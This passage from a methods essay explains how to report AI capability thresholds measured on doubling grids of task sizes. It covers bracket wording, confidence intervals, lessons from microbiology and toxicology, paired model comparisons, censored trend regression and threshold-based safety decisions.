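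Longer tasks extend the suite's range, so a horizon of 12 or 16 hours need not depend on a handful of tasks. But the longest tasks were already the least likely to have measured human times, and errors in their lengths affect the strongest models most. Open-ended tasks also make success harder to define. In one of the new tasks, models design an evaluation for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, yet rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If success meant a useful design, every model would score zero and have no measurable threshold on this task, even though METR's staff saw improvement.

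## Reporting the threshold and its uncertainty

Verma writes that an inference result is best read as "a sentence, not a scalar". For example, a threshold reported only as "16 steps" could mean that the model passed at 16 and failed at the next size, that the evaluator stopped testing at 16, or that the evaluator interpolated linearly between the results at 8 and 32.

### Wording for each outcome

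Verma uses two phrases to describe results on the variable-tracking test, with 85% accuracy as an example level. "At least 28k under the tested protocol" means that the model met the level at every tested length, up to about 28,000 tokens. It does not cover 32,000 tokens. The first attempt to run Qwen3-32B with a 32,000-token limit failed because the software could not reserve enough memory, so the tested range may have ended where it did as much because of hardware as because of the model. "Crossing bracketed between the 2k pass and the 16k decline" means that the model met the level at about 2,000 tokens and missed it at about 16,000, and that nobody measured where in between its accuracy fell below the level.

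Each phrase appears next to the last length the model passed and the first it failed, so readers can check the wording. But neither phrase includes a confidence level. Thirty perfect trials are enough to establish 85% accuracy but not 90%, and "at least 28k" would read the same whether the trials had established 85% or 90%.

The table extends this wording to the other outcomes, with numbers from the worked example or variations on it.

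| Outcome | Wording |
|---|---|
| The success rate crosses the level between two tested sizes | "50% threshold: at least 16, below 32 steps" |
| The rate still meets the level at the largest size | "90% threshold: at least 64 steps, the largest size tested" |
| The rate misses the level at the smallest size, but smaller tasks exist | "90% threshold: below 4 steps, the smallest size tested, if the model reaches 90% at all" |
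| The rate misses the level even on the smallest possible task | "The model did not reach 90% at any size, including 1 step" |
| The trials cannot show whether the rate meets the level | "The test did not establish 90% success at any size" |
| The evaluator interpolates | "About 24 steps, interpolated between 16 and 32 with a straight line in log-odds against log size" |

"At least 16, below 32" is clearer than "between 16 and 32", which doesn't specify whether the model passed at 32. "Above 64" is a slightly stronger claim than "at least 64", since a model that passes at 64 steps might fail at 65.

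Any of these phrases can describe either the raw counts or a confidence bracket, and the report has to specify which, because readers can't infer one from the other. For example, the weaker model from the first section has a 90% threshold of "below 4" on the raw counts and "below 8" with 95% confidence.

### The worked example in full

A full report on the worked example would begin with the model version, the prompt, the token cap and the scoring rule. It would then give the results:

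| Steps | Instances | Attempts at each | Correct | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 91.2 to 100% |
| 8 | 40 | 1 | 38 | 83.1 to 99.4% |
| 16 | 40 | 1 | 30 | 58.8 to 87.3% |
| 32 | 40 | 1 | 12 | 16.6 to 46.5% |
| 64 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 to 13.2% |

| Level | Bracket from the counts | 95% confidence bracket | Interpolated, not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least 16, below 32 | at least 16, below 32 | about 24 |
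| 90% | at least 8, below 16 | at least 4, below 16 | none given |

The notes under the tables could read:

> The evaluator fixed the five sizes and the 40 trials per size before testing, and drew the instances at random from one task generator. The intervals are Clopper–Pearson. If the success rate never rises with task size, each confidence bracket contains its threshold with at least 95% confidence, and both do so together with at least 90% confidence. The interpolated value comes from a straight line in log-odds against log size between 16 and 32 steps. Two other interpolation rules give 23.5 and 24.9. The value is suitable only for plotting because the evaluator tested no size between 16 and 32.

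The report gives no interpolated value for the 90% threshold because a value of 10 would suggest that the trials showed 90% success at size 8.

All this fits in two small tables and two paragraphs. If there is room for only one sentence, it could be, "The 50% threshold is at least 16 and below 32 steps, and the 90% threshold is at least 4 and below 16 (95% confidence each, 40 trials per size)."

### What is wrong with "23.7 ± 8"

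"50% threshold: 23.7 ± 8 steps" would be a bad way to report this result, although the numbers are not absurd. The first is the log-odds interpolation and the second is half the width of the bracket, so the range runs from 15.7 to 31.7 steps, almost the same as the bracket.

Reporting the threshold as 23.7 steps is falsely precise. Tasks have a whole number of steps, and one more correct answer at size 16 would have changed the estimate to 24.1. The choice of interpolation rule changes it by more than a step.

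An error expressed as a factor suits a grid on which each size is twice the one before better than plus or minus a fixed number of steps. The 90% confidence bracket runs from 4 to 16. Writing it as "10 ± 6" gives the correct range, but 10 is 2.5 times the lower end, while the upper end is only 1.6 times 10. The middle on a ratio scale is 8, with a factor of 2 on either side. For wider intervals, a symmetric error can give an impossible lower limit. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit more than 15 hours higher, and subtracting the same 15 hours would give a negative time.

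The most serious fault is that "± 8" doesn't distinguish grid uncertainty from sampling uncertainty, although the two need different remedies. The 8 is half the gap between two tested sizes, but a reader would naturally take it for a statistical error that more trials would reduce.

It is also unclear what kind of error the stated error of 8 steps is. If it is a standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 39 steps. If it marks hard limits, the interval ends below 32 steps.

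### How laboratories report thresholds from a few tested levels

Microbiologists, toxicologists and measurement scientists have long had to report a value when they know only that it lies between two points. Their conventions differ, and each has a weakness that an evaluator can avoid.

To find how much of an antibiotic stops a bacterium from growing, a laboratory usually tests a series of concentrations, each twice the one before. The minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) is the lowest one that prevents visible growth. Woodward (2026), in *Uncertainty undermines the validity of antimicrobial pharmacodynamics*, points out that a reported MIC of 2 mg/L is compatible with any true value between 1 and 2 mg/L, because the laboratory tested nothing in between. The reported MIC is the upper end of that range, and readers can work out the lower end only if they know which concentrations the laboratory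 tested.

That omission affects later calculations. Doctors may judge a dose by dividing the patient's total exposure to the drug over 24 hours by the MIC. For an exposure of 200 mg·h/L and a reported MIC of 2, the ratio is 100 hours. When Woodward treats the MIC as a range, the median ratio is 141 hours and the 95% range is about 98 to 203. The usual figure is almost at the bottom of that range, so it errs on the conservative side by understating what the drug can do.

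The MIC convention reports the upper end of the bracket, which is the concentration shown to work. For a model, the size shown to work is the lower end, which is 16 steps in the worked example. The model usually fails at the upper end, 32 steps. Reporting 16 is cautious if the reader wants to rely on the model, but a reader who wants to be sure that the model *cannot* do something needs the upper end, so it is better to report both.

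The formal notation for MIC data also covers results off the grid. *A multicategory logit model detecting temporal changes in antimicrobial resistance* represents a reading of $2^j$ as the interval $(2^{j-1}, 2^j]$, a reading at the lowest concentration as everything from zero up to that concentration, and growth at every concentration as everything above the highest. These three cases correspond to capability thresholds reported as "at least 16, below 32", "below 4" and "at least 64". The only difference is that an MIC may equal the upper end of its interval, whereas a capability threshold may equal the lower end.

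Results at the edge of the grid are easy to misreport. In *Network Analysis of Antimicrobial MIC Profiles Reveals Extensive Covariation*, a study of bacteria from Hungarian chicken flocks, the highest tested concentration was 512 µg/mL. The source workbook listed bacteria that still grew at that concentration as 1,024, which nobody had tested. The revised paper reports them as ">512" and ranks them as tied. Entering "128" for a model that passes at 64 steps, the largest size tested, would be the same mistake.

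Woodward also suggests narrowing the interval, with little extra work, by running a second doubling series that includes 3 alongside the usual one that includes 1. This cuts the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to a factor of about 1.5. An evaluator can do the same by adding sizes 6, 12, 24 and 48 to the worked example's grid.

Toxicologists traditionally reported the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which a study detects no statistically significant harm. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2023) says that this dose may still cause harm, and that the NOAEL is "critically dependent" on the spacing of the doses and the number of subjects.

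If an evaluator reports the largest size at which the success rate is *not significantly below* 90%, running fewer trials can raise the reported threshold. In the worked example, with 40 trials per size, the evaluator would report 8 steps, because the upper confidence limit at size 16 is 87%. With only 8 trials per size and the same 75% success rate at size 16, the upper limit is 97%, so the evaluator would report 16 steps. A confidence bracket avoids this problem because its lower end requires positive evidence of success. With 8 trials, even a perfect score has a lower limit of just 63%, so the 90% bracket would have no lower end.

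Toxicologists still report a single dose when the threshold lies outside the range they tested. The UK's Committee on Toxicity (COT) explains that if every tested dose shows an effect, the lowest may serve as the reference point, often with additional uncertainty factors. If no dose does, the highest typically becomes the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). A reader who sees only the NOAEL can't tell that the study found no dose with an effect.

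For these reasons, European regulators now prefer the *benchmark dose*. Toxicologists choose a change in response beforehand, fit a curve to all the results, and estimate the dose that produces that change. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, for EFSA, favour the method because it makes fuller use of the data and quantifies the uncertainty. They recommend averaging several fitted curves instead of relying on one. Regulators then use the lower limit of the estimated dose as the reference point, and the ratio of the upper limit to the lower measures the uncertainty. Little Pro (2018), in *What Is Benchmark Dose (BMD) and How to Calculate BMDL*, a secondary source, says that the US Environmental Protection Agency also prefers the method.

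Two of these habits transfer well to AI evaluation. One is to state the uncertainty as a ratio, which in the worked example is 2 for the 50% confidence bracket and 4 for the 90% one. The other is to base a decision on whichever limit is safer for that decision. Fitting a curve is harder to recommend on a sparse grid. Averaging over several smooth curves accounts for disagreement among them, but not for a sudden drop that none of them contains, and some models' counting accuracy does drop suddenly. An evaluator who fits a curve should therefore report the bracket beside it.

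More and colleagues also do not ask anyone to redo old NOAEL-based assessments, particularly when people's exposure is far below the safety limit, for example by more than a factor of ten. Likewise, a threshold of "at least 16, below 32" steps is precise enough for someone deciding whether to trust the model with a 500-step job.

**A value known only to lie in a range.** The GUM, short for *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, is an international reference on how to state measurement errors. For a quantity that almost certainly lies between two limits, when nothing more is known about it, JCGM (2008), the committee that publishes the guide, treats every value in the range as equally probable. The best estimate is then the midpoint, and the standard uncertainty is

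$$u = \frac{a}{\sqrt{3}},$$

where $a$ is half the width of the range.

On a doubling grid, it makes sense to measure width in doublings. A bracket is one doubling wide, so $a$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 0.29 of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.22. In the worked example, the 50% threshold would be 22.6 steps, and the range within one standard uncertainty would be 18.5 to 27.6 steps. According to NIST's *Evaluating uncertainty components*, such a range contains the true value about 58% of the time if the uniform assumption is right.

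To get an interval with high coverage, JCGM multiplies the standard uncertainty by a factor, usually between 2 and 3, which the report must state. This doesn't work here, because doubling the standard uncertainty of 0.29 gives a range of 15.2 to 33.8 steps, which is wider than the bracket itself. The 0.29 is therefore more useful as an input to later calculations than for reporting the threshold.

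Combining the uncertainties shows how much each source contributes. JCGM combines independent uncertainties by adding their squares and taking the square root. The straight-line estimate's sampling error of 1.8 steps is about 0.10 of a doubling. Combining it with the other uncertainty, 0.29 of a doubling, gives a total of $\sqrt{0.29^2 + 0.10^2}$, or 0.31. Running a hundred times as many trials would reduce the total only to 0.29. JCGM also warns against counting the same effect twice. An evaluator who starts from a confidence bracket has already allowed for sampling error and should not add it again.

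The uniform assumption is open to objections. In its guide, JCGM calls a probability that drops abruptly to zero at each limit "often unphysical" and notes that values near the middle may be more likely than values near the edges. If they are, a triangular distribution fits better and reduces the standard uncertainty to $a/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.20 of a doubling. For MICs, Woodward keeps the distribution flat but softens its edges, because laboratories make small errors when preparing concentrations.

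There is little reason to use a triangular distribution for a capability threshold. The evaluator tested sizes 16 and 32 because they are powers of two, so there is no reason to expect the threshold to be near the middle of that range. Soft edges, which leave some probability outside the bracket, are easier to justify because sampling error can produce a bracket that doesn't contain the threshold. For the 90% threshold, they would have to leave a lot of probability outside, since the model got only 38 out of 40 tasks correct at size 8.

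Two other objections seem stronger. First, the result depends on the scale. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 16 to 32, there is a 50% chance that it is above 24, but if it is uniformly distributed on a log scale, the chance is about 42%. Second, the uniform assumption ignores the scores at the two ends, which may help locate the threshold within the range. If the model had got 21 out of 40 right at size 16 and 1 out of 40 at size 32, a smoothly falling curve would cross 50% close to 16. NIST recommends the uniform model only when there is "no contradictory information".

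The assumption is more reasonable for a large group of models than for one, because if the grid was chosen without regard to the models, their thresholds may well fall at many different positions between the tested sizes. For a single important model, it is better to test a size inside the bracket, since JCGM recommends collecting more data when such a range makes up much of the total uncertainty.

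### What a single "effective length" hides

AI evaluators have a convention that resembles the NOAEL. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 language models on 13 synthetic tasks at six prompt lengths, doubling from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples of each task at each length. A model's "effective length" is the longest tested length at which its average score exceeds 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama2-7B, at 4,000 tokens.

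This single number was a useful corrective to the lengths that developers advertised. All 17 models claimed to handle at least 32,000 tokens, and only about half stayed above the cut-off there. But three models with the same effective length of 64K (64,000 tokens) turn out to be quite different:

| Model | Score at 32K | Score at 64K | Score at 128K | Effective length with an 80% cut-off | Effective length with a 90% cut-off |
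|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 87.0% | 81.2% | 128K | 32K |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 94.8% | 88.4% | 66.6% | 64K | 32K |
| GLM4 (9B) | 89.9% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 128K | 16K |

The last two columns apply other cut-offs to the published scores. GLM4's score starts lower but falls slowly, so its effective length ties for the longest of the three at 80% and is the shortest at 90%. The 85.6% cut-off alone does not show this change in ranking.

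Reporting only "64K" also omits the upper end of the bracket. The full result is "at least 64K, below 128K", so the true crossing could be almost twice the reported figure.

The headline number also hides near misses. GradientAI's version of Llama 3 (70B) scored 85.4% at 32K, 0.2 points below the cut-off, so its effective length is 16K. With 6,500 examples at each length, a score has a standard error of up to 0.4 points, and the cut-off has a similar error because it is also a measured score. The difference between an effective length of 16K and one of 32K could easily be due to chance. A raw bracket has the same weakness, but a reader who sees only the headline number lacks the counts needed to spot it.

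At the edges of the tested range, the reported results are ">128K" for Gemini 1.5 Pro and "<4K" for three models. One of the three, LWM, scored 82.3% at 4K and 65.0% at 128K, where the much larger Qwen2 (72B) had fallen to 53.7%. Another, LongAlpaca, scored 60.6% at 4K and zero from 64K upwards. The label "<4K" also suggests that these models would pass with shorter prompts, which nobody tested.

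The score at each length is an average over 13 very different tasks. In eight of them, the model has to find planted strings. A model that scored 100% on those eight would reach the cut-off by averaging only 63% on the other five, which include tracking variables and answering questions. So a report for one kind of work needs a threshold for that kind of task.

Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They note that grading by a cut-off lacks the detail needed for fine comparisons, and they report the score at every length along with two weighted averages. They also say that their scores do not show how results depend on where in the prompt the key information lies. Their full table lets a reader recover everything in the comparison above, which is not possible when the single number is quoted without it.

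*Jamba-1.5* (2024), a developer's paper on two new models, says they are the only ones with a "confirmed effective length of 256K tokens". Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed at 128K, the longest length in the original test, so its effective length was at least 128K and could have reached 256K. Jamba's developers could not reproduce Gemini's published scores and suspected that updates since the preview version had made the model worse. Nobody could check that suspicion if the effective length were reported without a model version and a date.

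### What to publish

A product name is not enough to identify a model version. Verma advises recording the exact revision, because a label such as "main" can later point to different weights, and keeping the raw answers so that others can score them by another rule. Evaluators should record the version and settings before the first run. Otherwise they have to rely on memory for settings that may have changed the result.

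If the model attempts each instance several times, the report also has to define success. Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that evaluators can use the same repeated trials to measure either how often at least one attempt succeeds or how often all of them do. The first measure suits work that somebody will check, and the second is better for unchecked work.

The 50% threshold depends on how repeated attempts are scored, so a report that says only "four attempts per task" leaves it ambiguous. Suppose the model in the worked example makes four independent attempts at each instance, and each attempt succeeds with a probability equal to the observed success rate for that size. The 50% bracket for a single attempt is "at least 16, below 32". If one success in four is enough, the model succeeds on 76% of 32-step instances and 10% of 64-step ones, and the bracket becomes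 "at least 32, below 64". If all four attempts must succeed, the rates are 81% at 8 steps and 32% at 16, and the bracket becomes "at least 8, below 16".

A stated confidence level never covers everything that could be wrong. In the worked example, the 95% confidence level accounts for random variation in which instances were drawn and how each attempt went. It does not account for a dip in the success curve between tested sizes, a different prompt, another task generator, faulty answer keys or a later update to the model. JCGM likewise says that the stated uncertainty of a physical measurement cannot include unrecognised systematic errors and is not meant to cover mistakes in recording the data.

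An evaluator who reports a threshold should publish:

- the exact model version and test date, the prompt, any tools, the token cap and the scoring rule;
- every size tested, which ones were added after the first results, and the rule for stopping;
- for each size, the number of instances, the attempts at each one and the number correct, with truncated, excluded and disputed answers listed separately;
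- the result for each instance, so that others can estimate how strongly repeated attempts agree or fit another curve;
- the definition of success when an instance has several attempts;
- for each level, the bracket from the counts, the confidence bracket, the confidence level and the type of interval used;
- any interpolated value, marked as such, with its rule and the two sizes on either side;
- the assumptions behind the confidence bracket and the sources of error that it leaves out.

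## Comparing models and fitting trends from bracketed thresholds

### How far apart two thresholds can be

Suppose model A has a 50% threshold of at least 16 and below 32 steps, and model B has one of at least 32 and below 64. B's threshold is higher, but the factor could be anything from just over 1 (32 steps against 31) to nearly 4 (63 against 16). If $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper ends of each bracket,

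$$\frac{l_B}{u_A} < \frac{T_B}{T_A} < \frac{u_B}{l_A}.$$

On a doubling grid, the thresholds of two models in the same bracket can differ by a factor of up to 2 in either direction, and those of models two brackets apart differ by a factor of 2 to 8. If B's threshold is "at least 64", it is more than twice A's, with no upper limit. If both are "at least 64", the ratio could be anything.

If each bracket has 95% confidence, these bounds on the ratio have at least 90% confidence. An evaluator who wants 95% for the ratio needs 97.5% for each bracket.

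Raw brackets can also separate models that are equally good. Suppose both models do very well at size 16 and very badly at size 64, and at size 32 A gets 18 out of 40 right and B gets 22. The difference at size 32 is 10 percentage points with a standard error of 11, but the raw counts put A's threshold below 32 and B's at 32 or above, so a reader might think B can handle tasks twice as long. Two models with a true rate of exactly 50% at size 32 would land in different brackets about 49% of the time. The confidence brackets give both models "at least 16, below 64", because scores of 18 and 22 are both unclear at the 50% level.

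Thresholds from fitted curves need similar caution. METR says that the error in comparing two models is somewhat smaller than the error in either model's time horizon, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, it doesn't think it makes much sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### Comparing success rates at one size

It is usually better to compare two models' success rates on the same instances of one size. This avoids grid uncertainty and removes much of the chance variation from drawing easy or hard instances.

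Suppose models A and B each make one attempt at the same 40 instances of size 32:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 11 | 1 |
| A wrong | 9 | 19 |

Suppose models A and B each attempt 40 tasks of size 32, and A gets 12 right while B gets 20. If both are clearly above 50% at size 16 and clearly below it at size 64, A's confidence bracket is "at least 16, below 32" and B's is "at least 16, below 64". The brackets overlap, so they don't show which threshold is higher. Comparing the two success rates at size 32 directly is also inconclusive. The difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of 10.7, so the 95% interval runs from −1 to 41.

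*McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 according to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), uses only the ten instances on which the models disagree. If they were equally good at this size, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models on Yiddish, gives the exact version. With $b$ disagreements in favour of one model and $c$ in favour of the other, $b$ follows a binomial distribution with $b+c$ trials and a probability of one half. When $b$ and $c$ differ, the two-sided p-value is

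$$2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

For a split of 9 to 1, this is $2 \times (1+10)/1024$, or 2.1%. Chance would rarely produce such a lopsided split, so B is probably better at size 32.

The test needs at least six disagreements to reach the usual 5% significance level, since a 5 to 0 split has a p-value of 6.3%. It can still work with as few as 20 instances. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example of that size in which one method is right and the other wrong on 8 instances, and the reverse happens on 1, for a p-value of 3.9%.

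The gain in precision comes from the covariance between the two models' results. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains, two models' scores on the same question tend to rise and fall together, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

In the example, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 10.7 points to 7.2, and the 95% interval becomes 6 to 34 points. The gain varies. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) found that pairing cut the standard error of a change in accuracy by about 40% when the images had digital corruptions, but by less than 10% under the most extreme disturbance. In METR's original data, Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between models' results across tasks. Some of that correlation arises because every model does worse on longer tasks, so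 the correlation at a single length is probably lower. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever a report covers two or more models.

Disagreements also arise by chance when a model repeats a test. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18. It rejected 4 of those 7 only the first time and 3 only the second, a nearly even split, as expected when a model is compared with itself.

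The evaluator should choose the size before seeing the results. The best size is one where the models are likely to disagree often, so sizes at which both almost always succeed or both almost always fail are poor choices. An evaluator who tests at all five sizes needs a stricter standard, such as the Holm correction that the same study of mechanical limits used. It requires the smallest of the five p-values to be below 1%, the next below 1.25%, and so on. The 2.1% in the example would fail if it were the smallest of five.

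A result at size 32 does not give the ratio of the thresholds, and it may not apply at other sizes. In the long-context test described in the previous section, GPT-4 scored higher than GLM4 at 32,000 tokens and lower at 128,000.

### Bounds on growth and doubling time

If the best model's threshold was at least 8 and below 16 steps a year ago, and is at least 64 and below 128 now, it has grown by a factor of between 64/16 and 128/8, or 4 to 16. That is two to four doublings in twelve months, so the doubling time is between 3 and 6 months. For growth by a factor $R$ over a time $\Delta t$,

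$$\text{doubling time} = \Delta t\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln R}.$$

A longer record narrows the range of possible doubling times because grid uncertainty is at most one doubling in either direction, however much the threshold has grown. If the threshold moved up six brackets in two years, the doubling time would be between 3.4 and 4.8 months. If it moved up twelve brackets in four years, the doubling time would be between 3.7 and 4.4 months.

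Sampling error can widen the range a lot. If the two confidence brackets in the one-year example were "at least 8, below 32" and "at least 32, below 128", the growth factor could be anywhere between 1 and 16. The doubling time would then be more than 3 months, with no upper limit.

Extrapolation increases the uncertainty further. In the original one-year example, steady exponential growth would take the threshold to 1,024 steps in 9 to 24 months. Two brackets can't show whether growth is steady, and even a larger data set may not. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four trend shapes fit METR's data about equally well. The 50% horizon would reach one month of human work in September 2028 on average if ability grows linearly over time, and in November 2027 if it follows a quadratic curve. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates are July 2032 and December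 2029.

### Fitting a trend to several brackets

Suppose an evaluator tests seven models, released four months apart, on sizes 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Their true 50% thresholds double every four months, but the evaluator sees only the brackets:

| Month | True threshold | Lower end | Upper end | Single value often used instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 11.3 |
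| 8 | 24 | 16 | 32 | 22.6 |
| 12 | 48 | 32 | 64 | 45.3 |
| 16 | 96 | 64 | none | 64 |
| 20 | 192 | 64 | none | 64 |
| 24 | 384 | 64 | none | 64 |

Each model's single value is the midpoint of its threshold bracket on a log scale, or the largest tested size if the model passed there. An ordinary regression on these values gives a doubling time of 6.6 months. Adding three more models that pass the largest size over the following year would raise the estimated doubling time to 11.4 months, although true growth had not slowed.

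*Interval-censored regression* uses the two ends of each bracket directly. It assumes that the logarithm of the threshold follows a line over time, with normally distributed scatter around it:

$$\log_2 T_i = \alpha + \beta t_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The doubling time is $1/\beta$. For each model, the method calculates the probability that its threshold falls inside the observed bracket:

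$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log_2 u_i-\alpha-\beta t_i}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log_2 l_i-\alpha-\beta t_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If there is no upper end, the left-hand term is 1. If there is no lower end, the right-hand term is 0. The software then finds the $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ that make the product of these probabilities as large as possible.

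Standard statistics packages can run interval regression. *Emerging Terbinafine Resistant Trichophyton Dermatophytosis, Testing Options and Alternative Treatments*, a review of a drug-resistant skin infection, describes the data format Stata uses. One column holds the lower end of each interval, another holds the upper end, and a missing value marks an open end. *Reply*, a letter by tuberculosis researchers, calls interval regression the correct approach for drug concentrations tested on a doubling grid. It adds that the method can combine results from grids with different limits, which is useful when evaluators add larger task sizes as models improve.

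In the seven-model example, if the thresholds follow the line exactly, the four closed brackets allow any doubling time between 3 and 6 months. The first "at least 64" result lowers the upper limit to 5.3 months, because a slower trend would not have reached 64 by month 16. The last two results do not narrow the range further. Every line in that range fits the brackets perfectly when $\sigma$ is close to zero, so software may return any one of them. The evaluator should therefore report the whole range.

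This regression also treats each bracket as certain, so any sampling error ends up in the scatter term. If the raw results are available, it is better to fit the trend and each model's success rates together. The reanalysis of METR's data does this and, assuming exponential growth, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

### Problems at the top of the grid

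Environmental scientists face the reverse problem when a pollutant falls below the level their instruments can measure. Sköld (2023), in *Trend detection with non-detects in long-term monitoring, a mixed model approach*, studied the banned pesticide lindane in Baltic herring. At one site, the last measurable reading was in 2008, and Sköld extended the record to 2030 with simulated readings below the limit. Replacing those readings with a fixed value weakened the estimated trend towards zero. Dropping them left the estimate unchanged after 2008. With censored regression, the estimate settled within a few years of 2008, once further readings below the limit added almost no information.

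Dropping the models that pass at the largest size can also bias a trend. Suppose three models released together have thresholds of 40, 80 and 160. On a grid that ends at 64, only the model at 40 stays in the data, although the typical threshold is 80. In the seven-model example, dropping the last three happens to give the right doubling time of 4 months. But the four remaining midpoints lie exactly on a line, so an ordinary regression gives a standard error of zero, even though the brackets are consistent with any doubling time from 3 to 6 months.

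Extending the grid partway through can also create a false trend. If every model has a threshold of 150, and the evaluator first tests up to 64 and later up to 256, the entered value jumps from 64 to 181, which looks like one and a half doublings of growth. Sköld simulated a similar change in reporting limits, and in some scenarios the methods that enter a fixed value produced a false trend in up to 100% of data sets.

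Censored regression is much more reliable, but it depends on the assumed line and scatter. Hafermann, Yokota and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple linear regression modeling with values below a lower limit of quantification*, found that it had the lowest bias and most reliable intervals even with 80% of outcomes censored, though their simulated data had the normal scatter that the method assumes. In an AI trend, the censored results are also mostly the newest ones, so the method can only continue the earlier trend. Zhang, Wang and O’Connor (2020), in *A hierarchical Bayesian latent class mixture model with censorship*, had this problem with antibiotic-resistant *Salmonella*. Most resistant samples still grew at the highest antibiotic concentration tested, so their average recorded value barely changed over the years. Zhang and colleagues therefore did not try to estimate a trend for them.

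The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reached a similar limit with tasks that require a model to find and exploit security weaknesses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the 80% time horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, excluding Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Leaving out any one of the earlier models kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the suite can't show how far ahead of the trend it is. AISI capped token use at 2.5 million per task for these results and could not calculate horizons without the cap. The cap keeps models comparable, but it means the trend describes capped performance.

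One remedy is to estimate growth only where the tests can measure it. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR calculated doubling times over the period when the fitted trend rose from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of a benchmark's task lengths. Another remedy is to link overlapping benchmarks on a common scale, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does to follow progress after individual benchmarks saturate. Nguyen and Fithian point out that such an index is harder to interpret than a horizon in hours. If a program generates the test's tasks, adding larger sizes is simpler than either remedy.

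### When grid error averages out

Using midpoints causes little error when there are many models, all with closed brackets, and their thresholds are spread widely around the trend, because midpoints that are too high and too low largely cancel. If the scatter has a standard deviation of at least half a doubling, using midpoints on a doubling grid shifts the average by less than 1% of a doubling. If the standard deviation is a quarter of a doubling, the shift can reach about 9% of a doubling.

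*Concave likelihood-based regression with finite-support response variables* (2022) found a similar pattern in simulations, where treating intervals as exact values worked about as well as the correct method when the intervals were narrow compared with the noise, but gave biased results when they were wide. In survival data, *Regression modelling of interval censored data based on the adaptive ridge procedure* (2018) found that using interval midpoints caused a bias that did not shrink as the sample grew. That analysis used a different kind of regression, so the size of the bias may be different for a linear trend.

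Errors at the top of the grid do not average out, because every model that passes there has a threshold at or above the value entered. Adding more of these models therefore makes the false slowdown look more certain. *Epidemiologic Evaluation of Measurement Data in the Presence of Detection Limits* found that entering half the detection limit could bias a regression unless only about 5% to 10% of values were below the limit. A set of recent models that all reach the largest size far exceeds that share.

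Errors shared by all models affect a trend less than they affect individual thresholds. If the instances are easy, every threshold rises by a similar factor, which moves the line up without changing its slope much. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in their slope than in any single horizon. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, they estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

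### Decisions at a fixed size

Kwa and colleagues note that many developers have committed to using measurements of specific capabilities to decide which precautions a model needs. Suppose a safety rule requires extra safeguards when a model can complete at least half of all 24-step tasks. A 50% threshold reported as "at least 16, below 32" doesn't show whether the rule applies, so the evaluator should test size 24 directly.

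The next step is to decide which error is worse. For a dangerous capability, it is usually worse to miss a model that has it, so the safeguards should apply unless the test shows that the success rate is below 50%. With 40 trials, a model would avoid the safeguards only if it had 13 or fewer successes. A model with a true rate of 50% or more would score that low less than 2.5% of the time. The opposite rule, which applies the safeguards only after at least 27 successes, would miss a model with a true rate of 60% about 79% of the time.

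But the cautious rule would require unnecessary safeguards for a model with a true rate of 30% in about 30% of tests with 40 trials. With 100 trials, where 39 or fewer successes are enough to avoid the safeguards, the share falls to about 2%. This gives a developer who wants to avoid the safeguards a good reason to run more trials.

If only a confidence bracket is available, a safety rule should use its upper end. Suppose the 50% bracket is "at least 16, below 32". A rule that requires safeguards once the 50% threshold reaches 24 steps would keep them on, because the threshold could be that high, but a rule set at 32 steps would not. Someone who wants to rely on the model should use the lower end. The worked example's 90% bracket, "at least 4, below 16", supports unsupervised use on 4-step tasks if a 90% success rate is good enough, but not on 8-step tasks.

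Test conditions should err in whichever direction the decision should err. AISI says its token cap understates what models can do, and it found that performance in larger simulated attacks would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. A safety test should therefore allow as many tokens as a determined user could afford.

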